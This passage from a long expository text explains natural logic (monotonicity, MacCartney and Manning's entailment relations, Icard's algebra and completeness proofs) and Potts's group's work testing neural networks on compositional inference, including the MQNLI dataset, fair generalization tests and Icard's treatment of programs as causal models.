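Worst cases can also be misleading. When we set a room to 70°F, we ignore the possibility that the heater will overheat one corner and leave the rest cold so that the average comes out right, because a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a version that weights each low-level intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the high-level one, and averages the error. Suppose that nine times out of ten, people who raise their total cholesterol to 200 do it by diet A. A model that predicts 75 cases is then exactly right nine times and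 wrong by 45 once, so its average error is 4.5, while its worst-case error is still 45. Which error matters depends on whether anyone is likely to try diet B.

Some approximate abstractions can be split into two steps, a small distortion of the system followed by an exact summary of it. The ideal gas law can be seen this way: we first assume that molecules collide without friction, and then replace their energies with a temperature. Beckers and colleagues show that combining two such steps gives an approximate abstraction, although the summary can magnify an error made in the detailed model. Splitting a given approximate abstraction into these steps is harder, and sometimes impossible.

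However, they prove that if each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, we can always find an altered low-level model that the high-level model abstracts exactly. The altered model has the same variables as the original but different mechanisms, and the theorem does not limit how different they are. If the low-level model is a neural network, the algorithm may exactly describe a system that has the same neurons as the real network but behaves quite unlike it.

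## How does natural logic compute whether one sentence follows from another?

Researchers can use the theory of abstraction to test whether a simple model fits a detailed one, but they have to propose the simple model themselves. The Stanford group took its simple models from natural logic when it studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Natural logic is a family of logics that compute entailment directly on the structure of sentences. These logics start from facts about words, such as that every cake is a dessert, and compute what each fact implies for the sentence the word appears in.

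Natural logic handles words like "every" and "some" precisely, without translating sentences into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". The better-known method translates both sentences into first-order logic and then searches for a proof. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, report that a 2005 system of this kind found proofs for less than 4% of the problems in one test set, because idioms, ellipsis and vagueness make ordinary sentences hard to translate. Programs that count shared words always return an answer, but they do badly with words like "every". Changing "every" to "some" in both sentences leaves the overlap the same but can make a valid inference invalid.

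### Monotonicity

"Every baker sings loudly" entails "every baker sings", where the broader "sings" replaces "sings loudly". It also entails "every young baker sings loudly", where the narrower "young baker" replaces "baker".

"Every" takes two arguments, a noun with its modifiers ("baker") and a predicate ("sings loudly"). A position is *upward monotone* if replacing the expression there with a broader one preserves truth, and *downward monotone* if replacing it with a narrower one does.

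| Quantifier | Noun position | Predicate position | A valid inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward | every baker sings loudly, so every young baker sings |
| some | upward | upward | some young baker sings loudly, so some baker sings |
| no | downward | downward | no baker sings, so no young baker sings loudly |
| not every | upward | downward | not every young baker sings, so not every baker sings loudly |
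| most | neither | upward | most bakers sing loudly, so most bakers sing |

In mathematical terms, a position is a function $f$. We write $x \le y$ when $x$ is narrower than $y or the same. Between sentences, $\le$ means "entails". Then $f$ is upward monotone if $x \le y$ guarantees $f(x) \le f(y)$, and downward monotone if it guarantees $f(y) \le f(x)$. Similarly, doubling two numbers keeps their order, while multiplying them by −1 reverses it.

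"Nobody" and "without" are both downward, meaning that each reverses the direction of entailment, so together the reversals cancel out. For example, "nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "nobody can enter without a passport". Being without a passport is narrower than being without a valid one, and "nobody" reverses the order again.

*Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) traces the general method to the Dutch logician Johan van Benthem, who published an algorithm for it in 1986, and to Víctor Sánchez-Valencia, who worked it out in his 1991 thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The algorithm starts at the top of the sentence's grammatical tree with a plus sign and moves down towards the words. It keeps the sign when it enters an upward position and flips it when it enters a downward one. In a position that is neither, such as the noun position of "most", it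 writes a dot, which means that nothing follows from a change there. "Valid passport" ends up with a plus, so we may replace it with something broader. Van Benthem and Sánchez-Valencia combined these marks with a rule for substituting one expression for another to form a proof system, the Monotonicity Calculus.

### Seven relations between meanings

The Monotonicity Calculus cannot represent exclusion. "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle", but neither "cat" nor "poodle" is broader than the other. Between 2007 and 2009 Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning, both at Stanford, built an inference program based on natural logic and extended the theory to cover exclusion.

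MacCartney and Manning compared meanings as sets. Two sets $x$ and $y$ divide the universe $U$ of everything under discussion into four regions: things in both sets, only in $x$, only in $y$, and in neither. Each region may be empty or not, which gives 16 patterns. In nine of them, at least one of the sets is either empty, like the set of round squares, or contains everything in $U$. MacCartney and Manning set these nine aside because such expressions are rare in everyday speech, which leaves seven patterns.

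| Relation of $x$ to $y$ | Example | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | $x = y$ |
| forward entailment | crow, bird | $x \subset y$ |
| reverse entailment | European, French | $x \supset y$ |
| negation | human, nonhuman | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ |
| alternation | cat, dog | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y \neq U$ |
| cover | animal, nonhuman | $x \cap y \neq \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ |
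| independence | hungry, hippo | all other cases |

The same relations can hold between sentences if we treat each sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. Equivalence and forward entailment then count as entailment, and negation and alternation count as contradiction. The other three relations count as neither.

### Carrying a relation up the tree

The next step, which MacCartney and Manning call *projection*, is to find how each operator changes a relation between its arguments. The table gives their results for four operators. All four leave equivalence and independence unchanged, and the result for reverse entailment is the result for forward entailment with the direction reversed.

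| Operator and position | Forward entailment becomes | Negation becomes | Alternation becomes | Cover becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | reverse entailment | negation | cover | alternation |
| some (noun or predicate) | forward entailment | cover | independence | cover |
| no (noun or predicate) | reverse entailment | alternation | independence | alternation |
| every (noun) | reverse entailment | alternation | independence | alternation |
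| every (predicate) | forward entailment | alternation | alternation | independence |

The alternation column shows why direction alone is not enough to determine how two sentences are related. "Every" and "some" are both upward in the predicate position, but only "every" preserves exclusion there. "Hot" and "cold" exclude each other, and so do "every cake is hot" and "every cake is cold", provided that there are cakes. But "some cake is hot" and "some cake is cold" can both be true.

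When two sentences differ in several places, the method changes one place at a time and combines the resulting relations with an operation MacCartney and Manning call a *join*. For example, "fish" excludes "human" (alternation), and "human" is the negation of "nonhuman", so joining the two relations gives forward entailment, meaning that every fish is nonhuman. The inference from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle" uses the same join. Changing "cat" to "dog" gives alternation and inserting "not" gives negation, so "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a dog". Changing "dog" to "poodle" narrows the noun, but "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so this step is also a forward entailment.

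Now take a pair with two quantifiers and a negation:

- *Some young baker does not eat every cake.*
- *No baker does not eat every dessert.*

In both sentences, "not" applies to the whole of "eat every …", so the first means that some young baker leaves at least one cake uneaten. We start with the innermost noun and move up.

| Expression | Changed to | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | dessert | forward entailment | every cake is a dessert |
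| every cake | every dessert | reverse entailment | "every" reverses in its noun position |
| eats every cake | eats every dessert | reverse entailment | "eats" leaves the relation as it is |
| does not eat every cake | does not eat every dessert | forward entailment | "not" reverses |
| young baker | baker | forward entailment | dropping an adjective broadens the noun |
| some young baker does not eat every cake | some baker does not eat every dessert | forward entailment | "some" preserves direction in both positions |
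| some baker does not eat every dessert | no baker does not eat every dessert | negation | "some" and "no" are opposites |

The last two rows lead from the first sentence to the second. Joining forward entailment with negation gives alternation, so the label is *contradiction*. This matches common sense, since a young baker who leaves a cake has left a dessert, and the second sentence denies that any baker does so. Each row depends only on the rows below it in the tree. The Stanford group later searched for intermediate results of this kind inside a neural network.

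*Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2008) describes a program, NatLog, that automates these steps. It parses both sentences and marks each position's direction. It then lists the edits that turn one sentence into the other, predicts a relation for each edit with a classifier trained on 2,449 hand-labelled examples, projects the relations upward and joins them. MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog on 183 problems from FraCaS, a collection semanticists wrote to cover particular kinds of inference. It got 70.5% right, compared with 59.6% for their 2007 system and 55.7% for always giving the most common answer. It solved 43 of the 44 problems about quantifiers but only 6 of the 25 about ellipsis. People had corrected the edit lists by hand, so these scores mainly measure the logic and the classifier. On another test, with longer,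 more natural texts and only two possible answers, NatLog alone got 59% right.

### Icard's algebra

MacCartney and Manning worked out their projection table operator by operator and had no proof that the method as a whole was sound, meaning that it derives only relations that hold. Icard took up both matters, and his *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language* (2012) explained the table's entries by a few general properties of functions.

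Write $x \wedge y$ for "$x$ and $y$", $x \vee y$ for "$x$ or $y$", 0 for a property that nothing has and 1 for a property that everything has. Two properties exclude each other if $x \wedge y = 0$. In its predicate position, "every" is *multiplicative*:

$$f(x \wedge y) = f(x) \wedge f(y).$$

"Every cake is hot and sweet" means the same as "every cake is hot and every cake is sweet". If $x$ and $y$ exclude each other, it follows that

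$$f(x) \wedge f(y) = f(x \wedge y) = f(0) = 0,$$

where the last step holds because no existing cake can have an impossible property. This is the reason that "every" preserves exclusion.

"Some" is *additive*, which means that it distributes over "or" in the same way:

$$f(x \vee y) = f(x) \vee f(y).$$

"Some" is additive, so if $x$ and $y$ together cover everything, then $f(x) \vee f(y) = f(x \vee y) = f(1) = 1$, and "some" preserves cover. "At least two" is upward monotone in both positions, like "some", but it is not additive. If exactly one cake is hot and exactly one other cake is sweet, then at least two cakes are hot or sweet, but there are not two hot cakes or two sweet ones. Expressions with the same monotonicity can therefore project exclusion and cover differently.

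Downward operators have matching properties in which "and" and "or" are swapped. For example, "No cake is hot or sweet" means "no cake is hot and no cake is sweet". Icard needed nine types of function, the three from the Monotonicity Calculus and six new ones.

He also gave a composition table, which takes the types of two nested operators and returns the type of the combination. This replaces van Benthem's plus and minus signs with a richer algebra in which the order of the operators can matter. In the bakers' sentence, "every cake or pie" amounts to "every cake and every pie", "not" turns the "and" back into an "or", and "some" keeps the "or". The position of "cake" is therefore additive. We can work this out once and then substitute any noun.

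Icard proved that the resulting system is sound. In his main example, "every job that involves a giant squid is dangerous" entails "not every job that involves a cephalopod is safe". The derivation uses the exclusion between "dangerous" and "safe", the fact that giant squid are cephalopods, and the opposition between "every" and "not every", so monotonicity alone can't establish the entailment.

The same properties also appear in grammar. Words such as "yet" and "ever" mostly appear in downward positions, and some phrases are more restricted. "No scholar has written about it in years" is good English, while "few scholars have written about it in years" is odd. "No" has the matching property for "or", which "few" lacks. The linguist Frans Zwarts had earlier sorted such phrases into classes, and Icard pointed out that the properties defining those classes are the ones his logic requires. This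 gives some support to the idea that speakers already keep track of these properties to form grammatical sentences.

### A calculus with a completeness proof

A sound system may still miss valid inferences. A system is *complete* if it can derive everything that follows from the assumptions in every model that respects the markings. In *A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions* (2013), Icard and Lawrence Moss, a mathematician at Indiana University, write that the work of van Benthem and Sánchez-Valencia contained no completeness results and left much of the formal detail implicit. They returned to monotonicity without exclusion, wrote the markings into the types of the words, and proved completeness for a language without variables. Their proof assumes that any two meanings of a basic type have some meaning above both and some meaning below both, and two of the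 rules depend on this assumption.

Icard, Moss and Tune (2017), in *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness*, added variables, which let us state assumptions about categories in general. One of their examples uses the assumption that if all members of any category run, then few members of it fly. From "all mammals run", the calculus derives "few marsupials deftly soar":

1. All marsupials run, because marsupials are mammals and the noun position of "all" is downward.
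2. Few marsupials fly, by the assumption about running and flying.
3. Few marsupials deftly soar, because whatever deftly soars also flies and the predicate position of "few" is downward.

The 2017 theorem covers a broad class of models but leaves open whether the calculus is also complete for the narrower class of "full" models, in which every function of a given type is a possible meaning. This is harder to prove because a smaller class of models makes more statements true in all of them. Moss and Icard (2022), in *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, proved completeness for full models for expressions without variables, using the same assumption about basic types as in 2013 and adding several rules to the five basic ones.

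These theorems concern only monotonicity, so even a complete calculus misses any inference that depends on other properties of the words. Icard's system with exclusion is sound but not complete.

Icard therefore came to the work with Geiger and Potts as a contributor to this logic as well as a theorist of causation. He finished his master's degree in 2008 at the Amsterdam institute that published van Benthem's history of natural logic as a report that same year.

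### What natural logic misses

Many inferences depend on knowledge of the world. Icard and Moss give the example of a floor made of teflon and coated with motor oil, which any reader would conclude is slippery. That conclusion doesn't follow from facts about which words are broader or narrower than others. In principle we could add the missing facts one by one, but we would have to know which ones to add.

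The method also fails on some inferences that look purely logical. It has no general way to combine several premises, so MacCartney and Manning left out the 44% of FraCaS problems that have more than one. They could handle "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" only by entering "men are mortal" as if it were a fact about the word "men". The Monotonicity Calculus also can't infer from "Pat is a clarinetist" that everyone who likes every clarinetist likes Pat. The markings for "every" cover what happens when we change the noun, but they don't connect "every clarinetist" to one particular clarinetist.

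Presuppositions cause a different problem, because the projection rule for "not" gives the wrong result for them. "He admitted that he knew" and "he did not admit that he knew" both imply that he knew, whereas an ordinary entailment would no longer hold once "not" is added. MacCartney and Manning left this problem to later work.

Joining can also lose information. If $x$ excludes $y$ and $y$ excludes $z$, then $x$ and $z$ might be equivalent, exclusive or unrelated. MacCartney and Manning found that joining randomly chosen relations leaves no information after five joins on average. An unlucky choice of steps can also lose a valid inference. "Some squid" entails "some cephalopod" in a single step, but Icard shows that if we first change "squid" to "octopus", we get independence, and no later step recovers the entailment.

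Neither MacCartney and Manning's method nor the Monotonicity Calculus can derive "someone does not cry" from "not everyone cries", or the reverse, although the two sentences are equivalent. Changing "not every" to "some" gives the cover relation, and so does inserting "not", but joining two covers does not determine how the sentences are related. The entailment from "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" to "some baker does not admit no idea" needs the same step. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem for its artificial test sentences by treating the two quantifiers as a single combined operator. Given the opposites "cries" and "does not cry", the operator for "not every" and "some" returns equivalence directly.

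## How did Potts's group turn compositional semantics into tests for neural networks?

The combined operators for pairs of quantifiers were part of a test for neural networks. Geiger, Cases, Karttunen and Potts wanted to ask networks hard questions about inference, so they needed a logic that gave every question a definite answer. By then Potts had worked for six years on whether a network can learn to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words.

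### Numbers in place of functions

In *A case for deep learning in semantics*, Potts (2018) explained to fellow linguists why this work should matter to them. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) He began with advice from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1970 that to say what a meaning is, we should first ask what a meaning does and then find something that does it. Lewis and his contemporaries chose functions. In their theories, the meaning of "sleeps" is a function that takes an individual and returns true or false in each possible situation, and combining "sleeps" with "Sandy" means applying that function to Sandy. Potts thought semanticists had hardly revisited this choice since. Vectors, which are lists of numbers, can also do what meanings do, provided there is a way to combine two of them into a third.

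The simplest version uses one rule for every phrase in the language. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the vectors of the two parts, each with $m$ numbers, then

$$\text{phrase} = \tanh\big([\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}]\,W\big).$$

Here $[\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}]$ is the two vectors placed end to end, $W$ is a table of weights with $2m$ rows and $m$ columns, and the function tanh maps each result to a number between −1 and 1. The phrase's vector also has $m$ numbers, so the same rule can use it as part of a larger phrase.

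In Potts's example, each vector has two numbers. One records how positive or negative an expression is and the other how intense it is. "Terrible" is (−1.00, 1.00) and "not" is (−0.10, 0.10). We multiply the four numbers for "not terrible" by each column of $W$ and add up the products. In each product below, the first number comes from a word and the second is a weight:

$$(-0.10)(0.06) + (0.10)(-0.14) + (-1.00)(1.24) + (1.00)(0.02) = -1.24$$

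$$(-0.10)(0.32) + (0.10)(-0.53) + (-1.00)(0.00) + (1.00)(1.06) = 0.975$$

Applying tanh gives (−0.85, 0.75), so "not terrible" comes out slightly less negative and less intense than "terrible". Potts picked these numbers by hand. In a real system, researchers would collect people's ratings of many such phrases, train the system to find vectors and weights that predict the ratings, and then test it on combinations that were not in the training data.

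Potts remarked that the effect of negation seems to be in $W$ more than in the vector for "not". We can check this by replacing that vector with zeros. The rule then gives (−0.84, 0.79), so almost any word with small numbers in its vector would soften "terrible" about as much as "not" does. The theory is still compositional in Montague's sense, because the parts and the rule determine the whole. But training fits $W$ to all the data at once, and every phrase uses it, so facts about the whole language enter into the meaning of each phrase.

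Potts disputed the usual defence of compositionality, that it explains how people understand new sentences. He argued that understanding could be systematic and predictable and still depend on who is speaking and what the conversation is about, and that everyday experience suggests it does. Machine learning researchers aim for *generalization*, or good predictions on data the system did not train on. Compositionality is one strategy for this, but a very restrictive one, since it withholds information that the system might use. Compositionality alone also rules out very little, whereas anyone can measure generalization with held-out examples. But Potts also saw that when a field judges work by scores, small gains on a standard test can crowd out scientific goals.

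Potts acknowledged that learned vectors are hard to interpret. He had chosen what the two numbers for "terrible" stand for, but training produces much longer vectors, and, he wrote, "one rarely has a solid intuitive grasp" of what their dimensions mean. Another model might be able to predict from these vectors which words entail which, but nobody could tell by looking at them. Potts suspected that any theory covering a whole vocabulary would have this problem, and Montague's successors had hardly attempted such a theory. He recalled a joke by the linguist Greg Carlson, who described asking his professors for the meaning of "life" and learning that it was, in essence, the unanalysed symbol **life**.

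The networks had the most trouble with the words that semanticists understand best, such as "every". If all meanings are the same kind of vector, "every", which relates two properties, has to fit in the same space as "baker", which is one property. Potts cited Samuel Bowman's 2016 Stanford dissertation, which had shown that even very effective networks can fail to fully capture the monotonicity of quantifiers.

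### From film reviews to logic

Researchers had tried less radical ways to join semantics with machine learning. In semantic parsing, a grammar still translates sentences into logical formulas, and the system learns only the weights it uses to choose among possible analyses. Potts and the computer scientist Percy Liang reviewed this work in their 2015 paper "Bringing machine learning and compositional semantics together".

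Potts had already helped build networks that combine words along a sentence's grammatical tree and learn everything else. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) parsed 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had three people rate each of the 215,154 distinct phrases in the trees, from very negative to very positive. These ratings let researchers correct the network at each step of composition during training, whereas earlier datasets had only one label per review.

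An earlier network of Socher's had given each word a matrix as well as a vector, so that words acted on one another rather as Montague's functions do. The number of weights then grew with the vocabulary. The 2013 network returned to a single rule for all phrases but made it stronger:

$$\text{phrase} = \tanh\big([\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}]^{\top} V\, [\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}] + W[\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}]\big).$$

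The new weights $V$ multiply the numbers in the two parts together, so one part can directly change the effect of the other. Without $V$, this is essentially the rule in the "not terrible" example. Accuracy at sorting single sentences into positive and negative rose from 80% to 85.4%. The network handled negation at different heights in the tree. It correctly labelled as negative a sentence about a film that doesn't care about wit or intelligent humour, although most of the phrases inside the sentence are positive. It also learned that in "A but B" the second half usually decides the sentiment. Potts later praised this finding but added that semanticists would regard the secondary meaning "but" conveys as its essence.

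In *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) moved from sentiment to entailment, testing whether similar networks could learn MacCartney and Manning's seven relations. Two copies of a tree-shaped network each turned one sentence into a vector, and another layer compared the vectors to predict the relation between the sentences.

One experiment used invented names for sets instead of sentences. Bowman and his co-authors made up 80 names and gave the network the relations between about half of the pairs, such as that $p_1$ is narrower than $p_2$. The network then had to predict the other relations, which requires the joins described earlier. The researchers removed every test question whose answer did not follow from the training statements, since even an ideal learner could not have known it. The version with multiplied inputs got 99.6% right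 and the plain version 94.0%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.8%.

In another experiment, the sentences were formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". The networks trained on formulas with at most four of these operators and were tested on formulas with up to twelve. Both tree networks scored above 98% on short formulas they hadn't seen before. Bowman and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a clear level of difficulty at which neural networks failed and other methods of inference worked.

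To train networks on ordinary English, researchers needed far more data. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Its 570,000 sentence pairs, which people wrote in a task based on image captions, made it about a hundred times larger than any earlier collection of its type. High scores on it turned out to be hard to interpret, because several groups found that networks could do well by exploiting accidental patterns in how people wrote the sentences. Logically difficult cases were also rare. For example, only 38 pairs had a negation in both sentences.

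### Systematicity and fair tests

Doubts about whether neural networks really compose meanings go back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human abilities come in connected families, a property they called *systematicity*. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) gives the example that anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" also understands "Sandy loves the puppy". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by the mind's ability to recombine known parts according to rules. They objected that neural networks offer no such explanation, because nothing in their design prevents a network from understanding only one of the sentences. A network that did work by recombining parts, they thought, would merely be one way of implementing the older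 theory.

Researchers turned this objection into experiments by testing networks on combinations withheld from training. In one version of SCAN, a dataset of simple commands by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, "jump" appears only on its own in the training data, and the test set consists of longer commands that contain the word.

A network may fail such a test because of its design. It may also fail because its training examples lacked information the test required, in which case no learner could have passed. In a 2019 paper, Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to tell these cases apart.

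Potts's group starts with a *composition tree*, in which every node has a set of possible values and every node above the leaves has a function that computes its value from the values just below. Arithmetic expressions and natural logic derivations both have this form. The group then defines a deliberately simple learner. It is given the tree's shape and the correct value at every node of each training example, and it records each function's inputs and output in a lookup table. A training set is *fair* if this learner can work out every test answer from its tables. This is guaranteed if the training set covers every combination of inputs that each function could receive.

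Their small example uses the logical connective ⇒ ("if … then"), which gives false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. The example has eight sentences, since each side can be true or false and the right side may or may not have a "not" in front. Four of them are enough for training.

| Training sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| true ⇒ false | false | false |
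| true ⇒ not false | true | true |
| false ⇒ not true | false | true |
| false ⇒ true | true | true |

One of the four test sentences is "true ⇒ not true". The learner has never seen it, but the third row shows that "not true" is false, and the first row shows that "true ⇒ false" is false, so the answer is false. If we replaced the third row with "false ⇒ false", the training set would become unfair, because "not" would appear only in front of "false" and nobody could tell whether it reverses truth values or always returns true.

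This test is also hard for its small size. In training, "true" on the left always appears with "false" on the right, and vice versa. Every test sentence breaks this pattern, so memorising whole sentences doesn't help.

By this standard, some published tests were impossible. A 2018 test by Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema held out every pair of sentences that are equivalent under De Morgan's laws, such as "all … not" and "no". Only those pairs showed how certain quantifiers combine with equivalence and negation, so a network's failure on them was not evidence about its design. Geiger and colleagues found the same fault in two tests that Bowman designed in 2013.

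### Building the multiply quantified dataset

The four built a dataset on this definition, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). It grew out of a 2018 manuscript, *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, in which a formal grammar generated the sentences and a theorem prover supplied the answers.

Every MQNLI sentence follows one pattern: quantifier, adjective, noun, "does not", adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The adjectives, the adverb and "does not" are optional. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and each adjective, noun, adverb and verb position has 100 possible words. There are more than $10^{26}$ possible sentence pairs, too many for a model to memorize.

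Geiger and colleagues isolated composition by simplifying the vocabulary. Words in the same position of the two sentences are either identical or unrelated, so the task doesn't require lexical knowledge, such as that a poodle is a dog. All the difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negations and modifiers interact. The composition tree pairs up the two sentences position by position, finds the relation between each pair of words, and projects the relations upward by the rules of natural logic, with one combined operator for each of the 16 pairs of quantifiers. The researchers produced the labels by translating the sentences into first-order logic and running a theorem prover.

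Random sampling would have made a useless test, because unrelated words nearly always give unrelated sentences. Even after the researchers balanced the relations between the smaller phrases, 98% of the pairs were neutral, so they sampled again until entailment, contradiction and neutral were equally common.

Geiger and colleagues point out that one regularity remained. The total number of times "no", "not every" and "does not" appear across both sentences is always odd in a contradiction and always even in an entailment. A program that used only this count and never answered "neutral" would therefore score about 67%.

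For the hardest version, the researchers generated the smallest kind of training set that is still fair and drew 500,000 examples from it. The networks also learned to predict the relation between each smaller pair of phrases, because the lookup-table learner has that information too. The researchers then tested the networks on 10,000 new pairs.

| Network | How it processes the pair | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
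|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | averages the word vectors of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree network | combines each sentence along its own tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM | reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | reads word by word and can look back at individual words | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Aligned tree network | combines both sentences in a single tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
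| Aligned tree network with multiplied inputs | the same, with a stronger rule like Socher's | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The four standard networks did worse than counting negatives would have, and making them larger didn't help. The ordinary tree network closely resembles the plain one that had done well on Bowman's formulas five years before, so following each sentence's grammar was not enough here. Geiger and colleagues blamed a bottleneck. Three of the four networks compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two, whereas natural logic compares them phrase by phrase from the bottom up. The fourth, which has attention, can compare individual words but can't repeat the comparison at each level of the tree.

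The aligned networks did much better because the researchers had built the comparison into their structure. The result shows that a network with the right structure can learn the task, though not perfectly, and results varied widely across the five training runs behind the 80.2%. It left open whether a general-purpose network could find such a structure on its own. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues reported that BERT, a Google language model with no built-in tree, reached 88.5%.

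### Can a new structure be a fair question?

The 2019 definition has come up again in a dispute over COGS, a 2020 dataset in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some of its tests put a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Others put a familiar structure in a new role. A noun phrase containing a prepositional phrase is an object in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and a subject in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, often score close to 100% on the word tests and about 0% on this structural test.

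In 2025 Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argued that the difference is fundamental and that the structural test is not well posed. A phrase with "in the oven" has a different logical form from a simple noun phrase, and the training data never show how the rule for subjects applies to that form. They also found that language models already trained on the structure elsewhere did well on the test.

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply that such results show only that these structural tests are harder than these lexical ones. They note that the 2019 paper presents its condition as *sufficient* for fairness but then calls it a "minimal requirement", which would make it necessary. They accept that it is sufficient but find it too strict as a necessary condition, because people readily understand a sentence whose subject has a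 structure they have never seen in that position.

Their explanation is that networks need training on noun phrases built in many ways before they treat noun phrases as one category. They added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to the COGS training data. When these phrases occurred as both subjects and objects, accuracy on the structural test rose from 0% to 32%, with large differences between runs. When they occurred only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. The added phrases therefore helped only if they shared the object position with the phrases containing "on the plate", which gave the network evidence that the two belong to the same category. In a related experiment, enlarging the training set by 60% with sentences of the original kinds made almost no difference.

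Much of the disagreement comes from the lookup-table learner. It does not form categories, so it can never extend a rule to an input it has not recorded, and any test that requires this counts as unfair by definition. People and transformers do form categories, and the 2026 experiments suggest that training data can contain good evidence for a category without containing the exact combination in the test. The appeal to human readers is weaker, since adults have had years of evidence about noun phrases and a network trained only on COGS has not. The dispute matters little for MQNLI, because its training sets meet the stricter standard.

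### What a good score leaves open

If a network fails a fair test, the cause must be the network or its training method. Passing is less informative, because a test has finitely many questions and many different procedures give the same answers to all of them, as with the three ways of adding numbers. Geiger, Richardson and Potts wrote in 2020 that there is "no formal relationship" between solving a generalization task and having any particular systematic internal structure.

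Potts's group designed a new test of how "not" affects entailments between single words. To prevent networks from passing by memorising pairs of words, they made sure that the words that differed between the two sentences in each example had never occurred with "not" in that phase of training. They believed that to pass, a network would have to learn the general rule that "not" reverses entailments. Every network they had prepared in the usual way passed, including one that averages word vectors and ignores word order, which scored 95.5%. The scores could not show whether the averaging network had learned the general rule or passed in some easier way.

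The researchers therefore moved from testing BERT's answers to examining its activations. They wrote the intended procedure as a four-line algorithm whose one intermediate result is the entailment relation between the two words that differ. They then searched BERT for an internal state that stored this relation and that BERT used to reach its answer.

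## How did an algorithm come to be treated as a causal model?

Anyone with a copy of BERT can overwrite one of its activations and run the rest of the network to see what changes. An algorithm on paper is a list of instructions, so before Geiger and colleagues could compare the two in 2020, they needed to know what it means to change an algorithm's intermediate result and what would follow from the change. They took the answer from *From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017), an Amsterdam Colloquium paper that does not discuss neural networks and is about the meaning of sentences such as "if Alf were in trouble, Bea would help".

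### Conditionals as simulations

David Lewis gave the classic account of such sentences in 1973. Roughly, the sentence about Alf is true if Bea helps in the situations where Alf is in trouble that are otherwise most like the actual one. Later philosophers, linguists and psychologists, including Katrin Schulz in 2011, replaced resemblance with causal models. They intervene on the model to make the "if" part true and check whether the rest holds.

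Icard liked this approach but thought the usual causal models left something out. They are called structural equation models because each mechanism is an equation, like the one for the flame of the gas grill. The equations have no order. A model's prediction is whatever set of values satisfies all of them at once, so, as Icard put it, they "do not simulate; they describe". Philosophers and psychologists have long held, arguably since David Hume, that people judge causes by running events forward in their minds. A program also runs forward, one step at a time. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science had already proposed programs as models of this kind of thinking, and in 2013 Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford published "Programs as causal models". Icard set out to define the idea exactly.

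### Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

Icard defines a program's variables as the values it stores. The program starts with some values, changes them step by step and, if it stops, leaves a final set. To intervene on a variable, we set it to the chosen value at the start and block every later instruction that would change it. To keep the definition general, Icard stated it for Turing machines, the abstract computers that mathematicians use to define what is computable.

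His main example has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who each want to help Alf unless the other is already helping. When Alf gets into trouble, each checks whether the other is on the way. If not, each prepares to go, and neither checks again. Five variables, all initially 0, describe the scene: $A$ (Alf is in trouble), $B$ and $C$ (Bea and Cam go to help), and $D$ and $E$ (Bea and Cam intend to help). The program has four instructions, and the table shows its steps under two interventions.

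| Instruction | We set $A$ to 1 | We set $A$ and $B$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| if $A = 1$ and $C = 0$, set $D$ to 1 | $D$ becomes 1 | $D$ becomes 1 |
| if $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, set $E$ to 1 | $E$ becomes 1 | $E$ stays 0 |
| set $B$ to the value of $D$ | $B$ becomes 1 | $B$ stays 1 |
| set $C$ to the value of $E$ | $C$ becomes 1 | $C$ stays 0 |

The middle column makes it true that Bea and Cam would both go to help if Alf were in trouble. The last column makes it true that Cam would stay away if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help. Icard argued that both sentences are intuitively right about the story.

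Suppose we read the same four lines as equations:

$$D = A(1 - C), \quad E = A(1 - B), \quad B = D, \quad C = E.$$

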